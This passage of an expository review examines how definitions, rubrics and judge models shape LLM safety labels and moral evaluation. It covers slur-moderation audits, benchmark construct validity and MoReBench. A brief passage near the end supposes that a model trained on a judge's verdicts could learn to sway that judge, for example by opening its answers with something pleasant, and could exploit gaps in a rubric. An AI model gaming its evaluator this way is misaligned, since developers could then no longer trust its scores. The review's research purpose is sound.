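Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested whether models respond to definitions at all. They collected competing definitions of six concepts, including terrorism, protest and hate speech, and had three recent models label the same texts under each one. To measure the effect of wording alone, they also paraphrased some definitions without changing their meaning. Swapping definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while paraphrasing changed 1.4% to 22.2%. For every concept and model, swapping had 1.8 to 7.0 times the effect of paraphrasing.

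Models therefore respond to what a definition requires, but a changed label doesn't always mean that the model has distinguished between cases. The 61.0% comes from Claude Sonnet 5 labelling fake news. Some definitions of fake news depend on facts about the outlet that published a story, and the texts were single sentences that didn't include such facts. Under five of the six prompts, the model gave at least 98.8% of the texts a single label, so a new definition mostly changed the labels of all the texts together.

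Labels for hate speech changed least. The four definitions may have implied the same label for most of the randomly drawn comments, or the models may have relied on what they had already learned. But when Mamaev and colleagues quizzed two of the models on the definitions of hate speech and three other concepts, one answered 83 of 88 questions correctly and the other 86.

The best evidence that detail helps comes from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026). They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to Bluesky's policy, then gave models either short descriptions of the labels or longer versions of the policy with detailed rules and exceptions. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a tool finds most of the target posts and is usually right when it picks one. On 1,000 random posts, the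 detailed rules raised F1 for finding violations by up to 25% and roughly halved the number of posts flagged, yet 95% to 96% of individual decisions stayed the same. Changing a few decisions in a hundred can make a large difference because only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules.

Flagging fewer posts at random would have lowered F1 here, because the models would have missed more violations and their remaining flags would have been no more accurate. The detailed rules must therefore have removed mostly mistaken flags. A stricter threshold might have done the same, though, if the models were already least confident about the posts they had wrongly flagged.

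### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested a much harder distinction, whether a slur is reclaimed or derogatory. They used the 300 posts of the IYKYK corpus, whose annotators belong to the groups the slurs target, and treated the majority's label as the correct answer. They audited four moderation tools (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), with Perspective API for comparison.

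The tools agreed poorly with the annotators. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, almost every tool scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labelling every post "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when their prompt included detailed definitions.

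WildGuard reports whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful, and has no label for reclaimed language. Chance and Chang counted a "harmful" verdict as "derogatory". WildGuard gave that verdict to every reclaimed post, so its F1 for finding reclaimed uses was zero. The result shows that a platform shouldn't use WildGuard to moderate this kind of speech. It is weak evidence of how well WildGuard performs its intended task, since the posts weren't requests to a chatbot.

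LlamaGuard 3 is a better test of whether a written definition is enough. Its hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race, which shouldn't include friends using a reclaimed word among themselves. But LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate, so the definition didn't make it separate the two cases reliably.

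### Why ShieldGemma's score rose

ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a text violates the policy in its prompt. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest overall gain in the audit. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for attacks as well as for reclaimed uses.

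| Slur | Average change for reclaimed uses | Average change for derogatory uses |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| All three | −0.13 | −0.06 |

Overall, the probability fell about twice as much for reclaimed uses as for attacks, so the statement may have helped ShieldGemma separate some posts. For the n-word it made almost no distinction, and for the b-word it lowered the probability more for attacks. The score rose mainly because ShieldGemma had been flagging too many posts and most of the posts were reclaimed uses, so flagging fewer posts of both kinds corrected more mistakes than it created. A program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would score 0.74 on this measure, higher than ShieldGemma's 0.64. The added statement also makes ShieldGemma more likely to miss a real attack.

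### Definitions that reappear in the explanations

The general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation received a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed labels were wrong more often than right. The gains may come from an instruction in the longer prompt to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, rather than from the definitions. The annotators had answered on that assumption, but the shorter prompt didn't mention it.

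The explanations changed more consistently than the labels. With the short prompt, models explained reclaimed uses of the b-word with words such as "affectionately" and "playful". With the long prompt, their explanations for all three slurs used words from the definition, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". "Reclamatory", another word from the long prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory.

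Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify decisions more than how they make them. The word counts are weak evidence for this, because a model that applied the definition correctly would also write that an attack is "not reclamatory", and the method ignores the "not". The mixed effects on the labels are stronger evidence.

The models also had to choose which of eight contexts a slur appeared in, such as a quotation or sarcasm. With the long prompt, which defined all eight, Gemma 2's overall accuracy rose from 25% to 41%, but its accuracy on posts with the b-word fell from 41% to 23%. WildChat's overall accuracy fell from 28% to 5% because it started putting every post into one of three categories.

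The audit has several limits. It reduces the annotators' answers to two labels, although a member of a group can also use a slur to insult another member, which is neither camaraderie nor an outsider's attack. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and newer models may do better. Chance and colleagues found that the annotators disagreed most about the n-word (an alpha of 0.06, against 0.21 for the b-word). This may partly explain why the tools did worst on that slur, because inconsistent labels pull kappa towards zero. With only 100 posts per slur, sampling error alone can easily shift kappa by 0.1.

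### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark has *construct validity* if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. A reading test in tiny print lacks it, because the scores partly reflect eyesight. One component is content validity, which requires a test to cover every important aspect of its subject. A safety benchmark that leaves out an important moral distinction lacks content validity, however clearly it defines "safety".

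In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment.

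Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, checked whether categories with the same name measure the same thing. They used five safety benchmarks whose categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of harmful requests and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and its scale. They collected answers from 13 open models and scored each benchmark's answers with all five scorers.

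The scorer from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, rated 97% of the answers to that benchmark's requests unsafe. The scorer from JailbreakBench, which requires specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

To test a category such as privacy, the researchers ranked the models by how unsafe their answers were on privacy requests in one benchmark, then did the same in another. If both benchmarks measure privacy, the two rankings should be similar, and more similar than the rankings for privacy and a different category, such as fraud, within a single benchmark. The table gives the average correlation for each comparison, where 1 means identical rankings.

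| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
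| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm narrowly pass the test. With 13 models, a margin of 0.003 is too small to be meaningful, and even fraud ranks the models in nearly the same order as the other categories in its benchmark. Three of the models had been altered to rarely refuse anything, which probably makes all the rankings look alike. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice narrowly fail.

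Privacy, political campaigning and hate clearly fail. A model's rank on "privacy" depends mostly on the benchmark. For example, the scorers disagreed about answers to a question on how to use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some counted any real explanation as unsafe, while others counted only answers with usable steps. Two developers could both add "privacy" to their lists and still differ greatly on which answers are unsafe.

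Scorers with strict thresholds and explicit rubrics gave more stable results across different sets of requests, which supports using detailed definitions. But JailbreakBench's scorer, the most stable, also flags few answers, so its results have less room to vary.

### Standing on the railway track

A model can detect a moral difference without expressing it in a label. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audits benchmarks for judging whether a request is safe in the situation a picture shows. In one pair of cases, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. One picture is taken from above a rail yard, and the other from the track.

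A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave the first scene an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the second 26.9%. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe, because neither probability reached 50%. Across 600 such pairs, it rated the dangerous scene as riskier in 88.0% but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. A model that scored scenes at random would rank 50% of pairs correctly and label both scenes correctly in 25%. For the two models that ranked scenes best, choosing a better threshold would have removed 32% to 45% of the part of the gap that chance doesn't explain.

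This is the opposite of ShieldGemma's problem with the n-word. If a model already ranks dangerous scenes above safe ones, making it flag more of everything can correct many labels. But if it ranks reclaimed uses and attacks about the same, making it flag less means that it wrongly flags fewer reclaimed uses but misses more attacks.

Better labels still might not protect the photographer. When the researchers gave two models 150 of the pairs without any safety instruction, Qwen3.5-2B warned of some risk in 55% of its answers about dangerous scenes and 45% of its answers about safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B did so in about a quarter of its answers for each type of scene. Neither model mentioned the track in the train example.

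A high score can also come from clues unrelated to danger. In this benchmark, the safe pictures came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web, and the unsafe ones tended to be larger. A rule that labels a picture unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. Of the seven commercial models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. On 88 pairs that Barrios and Barrios selected to remove this clue, the rule fell to 50% while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%. The two best-ranking small models also did almost as well when every picture was the same size, so they weren't relying on the clue, but the original scores couldn't have shown this.

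### Can people apply finer labels?

Adding levels between "safe" and "harmful" would preserve some of the distinctions that a two-way label erases, if annotators can use the extra levels. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset of safe and harmful requests. The researchers chose prompts that were difficult for a set of classifiers. The students wrote down what they thought the user wanted, then rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful".

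After the researchers reduced the four-point scale to two labels, the students' labels matched the originals 72.5% of the time. The students changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The overall share of harmful prompts therefore rose by only about three percentage points, although more than a quarter of the labels had changed. The prompts were unusually hard, so these results don't show that a quarter of WildGuardMix is wrong. The students also didn't agree especially well with one another, with a kappa of 0.55 on the two-way label.

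The new labels were somewhat more useful for training. With everything else held constant, a classifier's average F1 on outside tests was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 when it was also trained on their descriptions of what users wanted. But a good description didn't guarantee a good label. In a few cases, two versions of a classifier described the user's goal in much the same words but gave opposite labels.

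In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept five levels in a dataset of 1.5 million examples involving images. For users' requests and chatbots' answers, they ran three existing safety classifiers and combined the results into a level. If all three classified an answer as safe, it went into "safe core", and if they disagreed, it went into one of three levels in between. These levels measure how much the classifiers disagree, not how bad something is, so an answer that all three wrongly classify as safe gets the safest label.

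People found neighbouring levels hard to tell apart. When annotators assigned levels to 600 examples, their most common choice matched the dataset's level 52.5% of the time and was within one level 83.8% of the time. Guessing among five equally common levels would give 20% and 52%. In a separate test on pairs of examples, annotators judged the higher-level example riskier in 61.8% of pairs one level apart and 80.2% of pairs further apart.

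The five levels still produced better classifiers than two-way labels. The largest classifier agreed with people more often than its training labels did, with exact matches 59.8% of the time. Training can average out many small errors, but a moderator who must remove everything from level three upwards can't, because each decision depends on the boundary between levels two and three, which people often confuse.

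### When a new definition helps

A definition can't help if the evaluator doesn't use it. Chance and Chang couldn't steer WildGuard or LlamaGuard 3 by rewriting the prompt, and when Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's full policy to a model from the Llama Guard family, it still did worse than the general model it was built from. Models that do process a policy may follow it only loosely. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) finds that existing models often recognize risky images but don't reliably follow a changed policy, and that training on pairs of cases near the boundary helps. Exceptions may be especially hard to follow. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), models generally answered less consistently from one run to the next when the definition included exceptions, and the obvious way to separate reclaimed slurs from hateful ones is to write an exception.

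A detailed definition also works only if the case includes the facts it depends on. Bluesky's rules mostly concern what a post shows or says, so a model can check them against the post. But whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who wrote it, which the post often doesn't reveal. If a model can't identify reclaimed uses, it can follow an instruction to protect them only by becoming more lenient with everyone who uses the slur.

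Developers can check whether a more detailed definition helps a tool separate the cases by comparing it with the old definition at the same rate of flagging. Suppose a tool flags 60 of 100 posts, and only 40 after someone adds an exception for reclaimed use. The developers should then raise the threshold under the old definition until the tool also flags 40. If 24 of those 40 posts are attacks, and 24 of the 40 flagged under the new definition are too, the exception worked no better than a stricter threshold. If 35 of the 40 flagged under the new definition are attacks, the exception helped the tool separate the cases. The tool's explanations wouldn't settle the question, because they might use the words of the new definition either way.

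## Do judges without a list notice what lists omit?

A better definition only helps with a distinction that somebody has already thought of. Supporters of whole-case judgement expect a judge without a list to notice others too. The philosophical argument against lists makes this plausible, and in the medical training experiment, a panel of models judging without the rubric preferred the untrained model. But that panel's instructions named qualities to look for, and judges without a list may also respond to things that don't matter.

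### Recording facts and judging violations

Suppose an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive. The landlord could ask someone to record which of these features each dog has and then apply the ban mechanically, or ask them directly whether each dog breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that these two methods give different answers, even though the rule depends only on those three features.

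The researchers wrote four rules: this one, a dress code, a school meal policy and guidelines for online comments. Each banned anything with at least one of three features. For each rule, online workers labelled 2,000 images or comments. One group recorded the features without knowing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a worker reported any of them. Another group read the rule, said whether the case broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict. Twenty people in each group labelled each case.

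People who judged violations were more lenient under all four rules. In this group, the share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation was on average 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and pets, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. They also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Lack of context doesn't explain the gap. A third group recorded features after learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school, and their labels still differed from those of the people judging violations. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone.

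The difference carried over to AI systems. The researchers trained classifiers on each set of labels and compared them with people's verdicts. The ones trained on recorded features were less accurate and found too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it would if 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted.

A rubric resembles the method that did worse here, because its verdict also comes from separate checks. Even a rubric that lists every relevant feature may therefore lead to verdicts that people wouldn't reach.

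But the study doesn't show that judges without a list notice what lists omit. Both groups worked with the same three features, and nobody could cite a fourth. The gap between the groups for meals and pets ran almost entirely in one direction, as it would if the judges without a list simply wanted stronger evidence before calling something a violation. If they had noticed, say, that one large dog was a guide dog and another had bitten a child, their verdicts should have been more lenient in some cases and harsher in others. A stricter threshold for each feature might remove much of the gap.

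### Twenty-three thousand criteria from philosophers

Researchers can find out what a list omits by comparing it with what someone else notices in the same case. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a large set of lists for this purpose. For this dataset, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas an AI system advises a person, and in others it must act by itself. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018, and a second expert reviewed every rubric.

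The experts gave each criterion a weight from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one. An answer satisfies a positive criterion by including the point and a negative one by avoiding it. Its score is the weight of the criteria it satisfies as a percentage of the total weight, ignoring the signs. If a rubric has weights of +3, +2 and −3, an answer that fails only the +2 criterion scores 6/8, or 75%.

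The score is meant to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. To test this, some experts wrote careful arguments about 30 of the dilemmas, and others argued equally carefully for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the rubrics didn't favour either side. The low scores also show that a good argument can omit much of what another expert would list, especially when it is only about 500 words long.

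AI models' written reasoning met about 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those for explaining how conflicting considerations bear on one another.

### Models that write their own lists

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underrates models because an answer to a dilemma needn't mention everything the model noticed. They therefore had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done, and asked a judge model whether each of the philosophers' criteria made the same point as one of the model's. The table shows the results for 100 dilemmas, weighted by the importance of the criteria.

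| Model | Score of the model's ordinary answers | Philosophers' criteria covered by the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The last row is a reason for caution. Llama 3.2 3B has only three billion parameters, yet its lists covered nearly as much as those of the leading models, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their ordinary answers scored much lower. Perhaps small models do know most of what philosophers would mention, but the judge model may also have accepted loose matches, as judge models often do when they apply rubrics.

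Zhu and Lazar's coverage figure seems to depend heavily on the method used. When they instead compared the texts by numerical similarity across all 500 public dilemmas, only 53.5% of the philosophers' points had a close match on the models' lists. That figure is probably too low, because this method can miss the same idea in different words, while 89% may be too high. A useful control would be to compare a model's list for one dilemma with the philosophers' list for an unrelated one. If the judge model still found many matches, most of the coverage would come from points that suit almost any dilemma, such as "considers everyone affected".

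Longer lists also have more chances to match. In a separate sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the philosophers about 23.

### What each side missed

Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers raised. They chose the 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, and counted a point only if neither the similarity measure nor GPT-5.4 found a counterpart. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 points unique to the models and 2,542 unique to the philosophers, a ratio of 2.26.

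In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary article about a favourite band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosophers mentioned that the other band members might be blameless, and that another journalist might write the article anyway. Only GPT-5.4 mentioned that being a lifelong fan could bias the journalist, and that the journalist should consult an editor.

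The count gives all these points equal weight, although the innocence of the other band members probably matters more than a reminder to consult an editor. Many of the models' extra points were also about how to reason rather than what was at stake. Two categories, "practical wisdom or framing" and "epistemic humility", account for 80% of the models' lead. Without them, the ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.4. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people wouldn't count such advice as substantive moral considerations.

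The models did add some clearly moral points. They had 185 unique points about deception or manipulation, compared with the philosophers' 23. But the philosophers had 101 about general duties or rights, compared with the models' 31. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 added about five points per dilemma to the philosophers' list and missed nearly two of theirs. If even half of its additions are worth having, asking a model what a list omits is an easy way to improve the list, but replacing the philosophers' list with the model's would lose the points the model missed.

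None of this shows that models can weigh the considerations they list. A model might list both the singer's victims and the journalist's career, then give the career far too much weight. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric mainly shows what a model knows, and that rubrics can't fully test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations behind it.

### When criteria become more general

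MoReBench instructed philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet, not ones tied to a single line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of their 11,450 public criteria didn't follow this instruction. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The average model's score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The 44% depends heavily on the judge, since GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar compared. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, only 23.8% of the philosophers' criteria were marked as failed by all three models, though this was still much higher than the 5.8% for criteria written by models.

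Some of the original criteria do seem too narrow. One required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist with "an unclear path forward". The new version covers the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on future care. A good answer could easily meet that version without mentioning the therapist's position.

But more general criteria give more answers the same score. When Zhu and Lazar rescored five models on only the criteria they had changed, the models satisfied between 94% and 97% of them, up from between 52% and 59% before the rewrite. A criterion that almost every answer meets can hardly separate good answers from bad ones. MoReBench also told its experts to make criteria specific to each dilemma, which conflicts with making them general. The higher scores show that the old criteria required particular points that many answers left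 out. To learn whether those points mattered, someone would have to compare the answers that included them with those that didn't.

### A drunk man at the station

A judge without a list can also be influenced by something that should make no difference. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 short stories and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The researchers removed anything extreme enough to excuse someone from their usual duties, such as a death in the family.

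They placed the stories before questions from three existing datasets. The first asks the model to choose between two actions. It includes 687 scenarios where the right choice is clear, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. They took 500 everyday situations from the second and asked the model to call each one good, acceptable or wrong. The third consists of longer personal conflicts from Reddit. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the answer in question.

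| Model | Right action in clear cases, no story | Right action, unpleasant story | "Wrong" verdict on situations, no story | "Wrong" verdict, neutral story | "Wrong" verdict, unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

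The 30-point fall in clear cases comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, while the other three models barely changed. Even neutral stories lowered Llama's figure to 75.1%, so most of the fall came from adding any story, whatever its content.

The verdicts on situations are more worrying for evaluation, because judge models are used to judge what others have done. After an unpleasant story, all four models became much harsher, including GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of them. Part of the effect may come from the set-up. The story appeared in the model's general instructions, followed by the words "Later, you are asked to evaluate the following scenario", so a model might have taken the story as part of what it had to judge.

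Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help on the clear cases, and it made some models more sensitive to that context. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering didn't help much either. In one case, it treated a story about an untidy roommate as a clue to what the user would probably do next. The effect of irrelevant context was also less predictable on the Reddit conflicts, where the same kind of story shifted different models in different directions.

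*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) compared models with human annotators and found that emotion systematically shifted only the models' moral judgements. People might still be as easy to influence. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so, though critics dispute such findings. Models can also react to the form of a question. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, by Oh and Demberg, found that the way researchers present the options had biased earlier results.

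### Newer models and noisier cases

The case itself can also contain irrelevant material. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with members of the public. On standard dilemmas from earlier research, none of the models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered morally, according to raters. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and three of the six models did worse than the public. Raters would choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer over the public's about 41% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored the public, because the researchers used the best human answer to each case but the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which counts against assuming that experts notice more.

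Models have improved since then. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reused Shaw and colleagues' stories with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, both alone and with a story, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation added. The average similarity between lists made with and without the extra material was 0.80 to 0.86 out of 1, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 between lists for unrelated cases. The extra material often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about.

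This doesn't show that the newer models would resist the effect on verdicts. A judge could list the same considerations before and after reading about the drunk man and still judge more harshly the second time. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues also point out that a model could pass their test by giving the same generic list every time.

### A check on a list, or a replacement for it?

Whole-case judgement is most useful for finding cases that deserve another look. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a judge without a rubric compares 1,000 pairs of answers with equal rubric scores and strongly prefers one answer over the other in 100 of the pairs. People then read those 100 pairs. In 80, they find that the judge was reacting to tone or some other irrelevant detail, but in the other 20, they find an important difference that the rubric omits.

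If the developers used the judge's verdicts as the reward, nobody would read those pairs, and all 80 mistakes would go into training. The trained model could also learn to produce whatever sways the judge. After pleasant stories, the average probability that GPT-4.1 gave to "good" rose from 12.6% to 28.3%, so the trained model might learn to begin its answers with something pleasant. This is only a guess, because Shaw and colleagues' models judged situations rather than other models' answers, but the incentive would be the same as for adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

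It is also hard to know when a judge without a list is wrong. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, want evaluators to assess whether moral reasoning is reasonable and consistent, since reasonable people can disagree about the right verdict. Developers can test consistency by adding an irrelevant story to a case and checking whether the verdict changes. But this test can't reveal what a judge never notices, so a judge model that always overlooks the blameless members of the band can still pass.

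## Finding missing distinctions before training

Developers can't add a missing distinction to a rubric until someone finds it. Reading a trained model's answers may reveal it, but by then the model has learned to exploit the gap. Developers can look for gaps earlier by using people's ratings, preference data or demonstrations, or by searching for bad answers that score well.

### Discovering criteria while grading

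The easiest method is to read some answers before settling the criteria. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool for writing automatic checks. The outputs to be checked were names of people, companies and so on that a model had extracted from tweets. The participants chose criteria, graded some of the outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the tool's checks matched their grades.

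Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Some wanted to add a criterion after they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

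When people add a criterion because of a model output they have just read, they have probably found a distinction that their list omitted. It is harder to tell why they relax one, because they may have realized that it was too strict or they may have got used to the model's faults. Developers could ask someone who hasn't seen the outputs whether the relaxed version is acceptable.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would let people settle their criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model produces new kinds of output. Their study had nine people do one task, so it can't show how common this is. But training is meant to change a model's outputs, so a rubric that suits them before training may not suit them afterward.

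### Contrast pairs

A *contrast pair* is two cases that match on every listed criterion but differ in one respect that people think matters. To test the criterion "advises seeing a doctor", a developer could write two answers of the same length to a question about chest pain, one with a reasoned warning and the other with a stock sentence. If both get the same score but doctors strongly prefer one, the rubric has erased a distinction. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite for hate speech detectors, similarly compares hateful posts with harmless ones that resemble them, such as posts that use reclaimed slurs.

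A few pairs are enough, and nobody has to work out afterwards which distinction is missing, because the writer built it into the pairs. For the same reason, the method can only test distinctions that somebody already suspects are missing. The writer also has to avoid accidental clues, like the picture sizes that revealed which scenes were dangerous in one safety benchmark.

Developers can run the opposite test with pairs that should get the same verdict. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) rewords answers, or adds phrases that don't change their substance, and checks whether a scoring model reverses its ranking. In one example, the model scored an answer that dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to August 2, 1776, higher than one that gave July 4. The ranking reversed when the researchers added a warning that the first answer might be harmful or misleading and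 a sentence calling the other helpful and safe.

This test finds irrelevant influences on a score rather than missing distinctions, but it helps developers interpret contrast pairs. Suppose the reasoned warning scores two points higher than the stock sentence. If harmless rewording often moves a score by three points, the two-point difference is no evidence that the evaluation measures what the doctors care about.

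### Separating noise from a real split

Repeated ratings can reveal a distinction nobody suspected, if developers can separate it from rater noise. To do that, they need at least two people to give each answer a whole-case rating, and some of those people to rate the same answer again.

Suppose 100 answers have the same rubric score, and raters accept answers half the time. The variance of the ratings is then 0.25, whatever the reason for the disagreement. The table shows three possible reasons and what developers should expect to see in each case. The figures assume that raters make mistakes independently and don't remember their earlier verdicts.

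| Reason for the disagreement | Both raters accept | Raters disagree | Both raters reject | Same person changes verdict on rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are guessing | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Half the answers are good, and raters misjudge one in ten | 41 | 18 | 41 | 18% |
| Half the raters accept everything, and half reject everything | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0% |

The variance that comes from real differences between the answers can be estimated by subtracting the square of the overall acceptance rate from the share of answers that both raters accept. Suppose half the answers are good, each rater accepts half, and both accept the same 41%. The estimate is 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16, and the remaining 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25 is noise. If the raters are guessing, both accept only 25% of the answers, and the estimate is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The calculation works because two people's accidental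 mistakes rarely coincide, so they agree more often than chance only if they are responding to something in the answers.

The estimate is also zero when half the raters accept everything and half reject everything. But those raters never change their verdicts, so their disagreement comes from applying different standards to the same answers, not from carelessness.

Developers can easily miss a distinction on which people hold opposite views. Suppose half the raters accept only reasoned warnings and half accept only brief stock advice. Two raters picked at random will then disagree about half the time, as they would if they were guessing. But each rater is consistent, so developers can see the split if they calculate the estimate separately for each rater or group of raters.

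Rare distinctions take many more ratings to detect. With 100 answers and an acceptance rate of one half, chance typically moves the estimate of real variance by about 0.025, so an estimate of 0.16 is clear evidence of a distinction. If only one answer in a hundred is bad, and raters still misjudge one in ten, the real variance is about 0.006. Developers would need two ratings on each of roughly 900 answers for that variance to be twice the typical chance error.

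A large estimate doesn't show what the distinction is, and it could reflect a shared prejudice. Someone still has to read the answers that both raters rejected and ask why they rejected them.

Choices between answers can also show that the listed criteria don't explain someone's judgement. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) looks for weights that would make a rubric's total agree with every choice a rater has made. It tests this on 80 people, using up to eight choices from each. Suppose a doctor chooses a more accurate answer over a clearer one, so accuracy must have the greater weight. If the doctor chooses the clearer answer in another pair with exactly the same trade-off, no fixed weights fit both choices. The doctor may have been careless, or the second patient may have been in an emergency that the rubric didn't record. Developers can ask the doctor about the conflicting choices to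 find out.

### Hidden groups in medical images

Researchers in medical imaging encountered a related problem before rubrics became common. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines labels that cover several kinds of case. A model can be accurate on average and still do badly on one kind, with performance gaps of up to 20% in the paper's experiments. The paper also tests three techniques for finding the kinds of case on which a model does badly.

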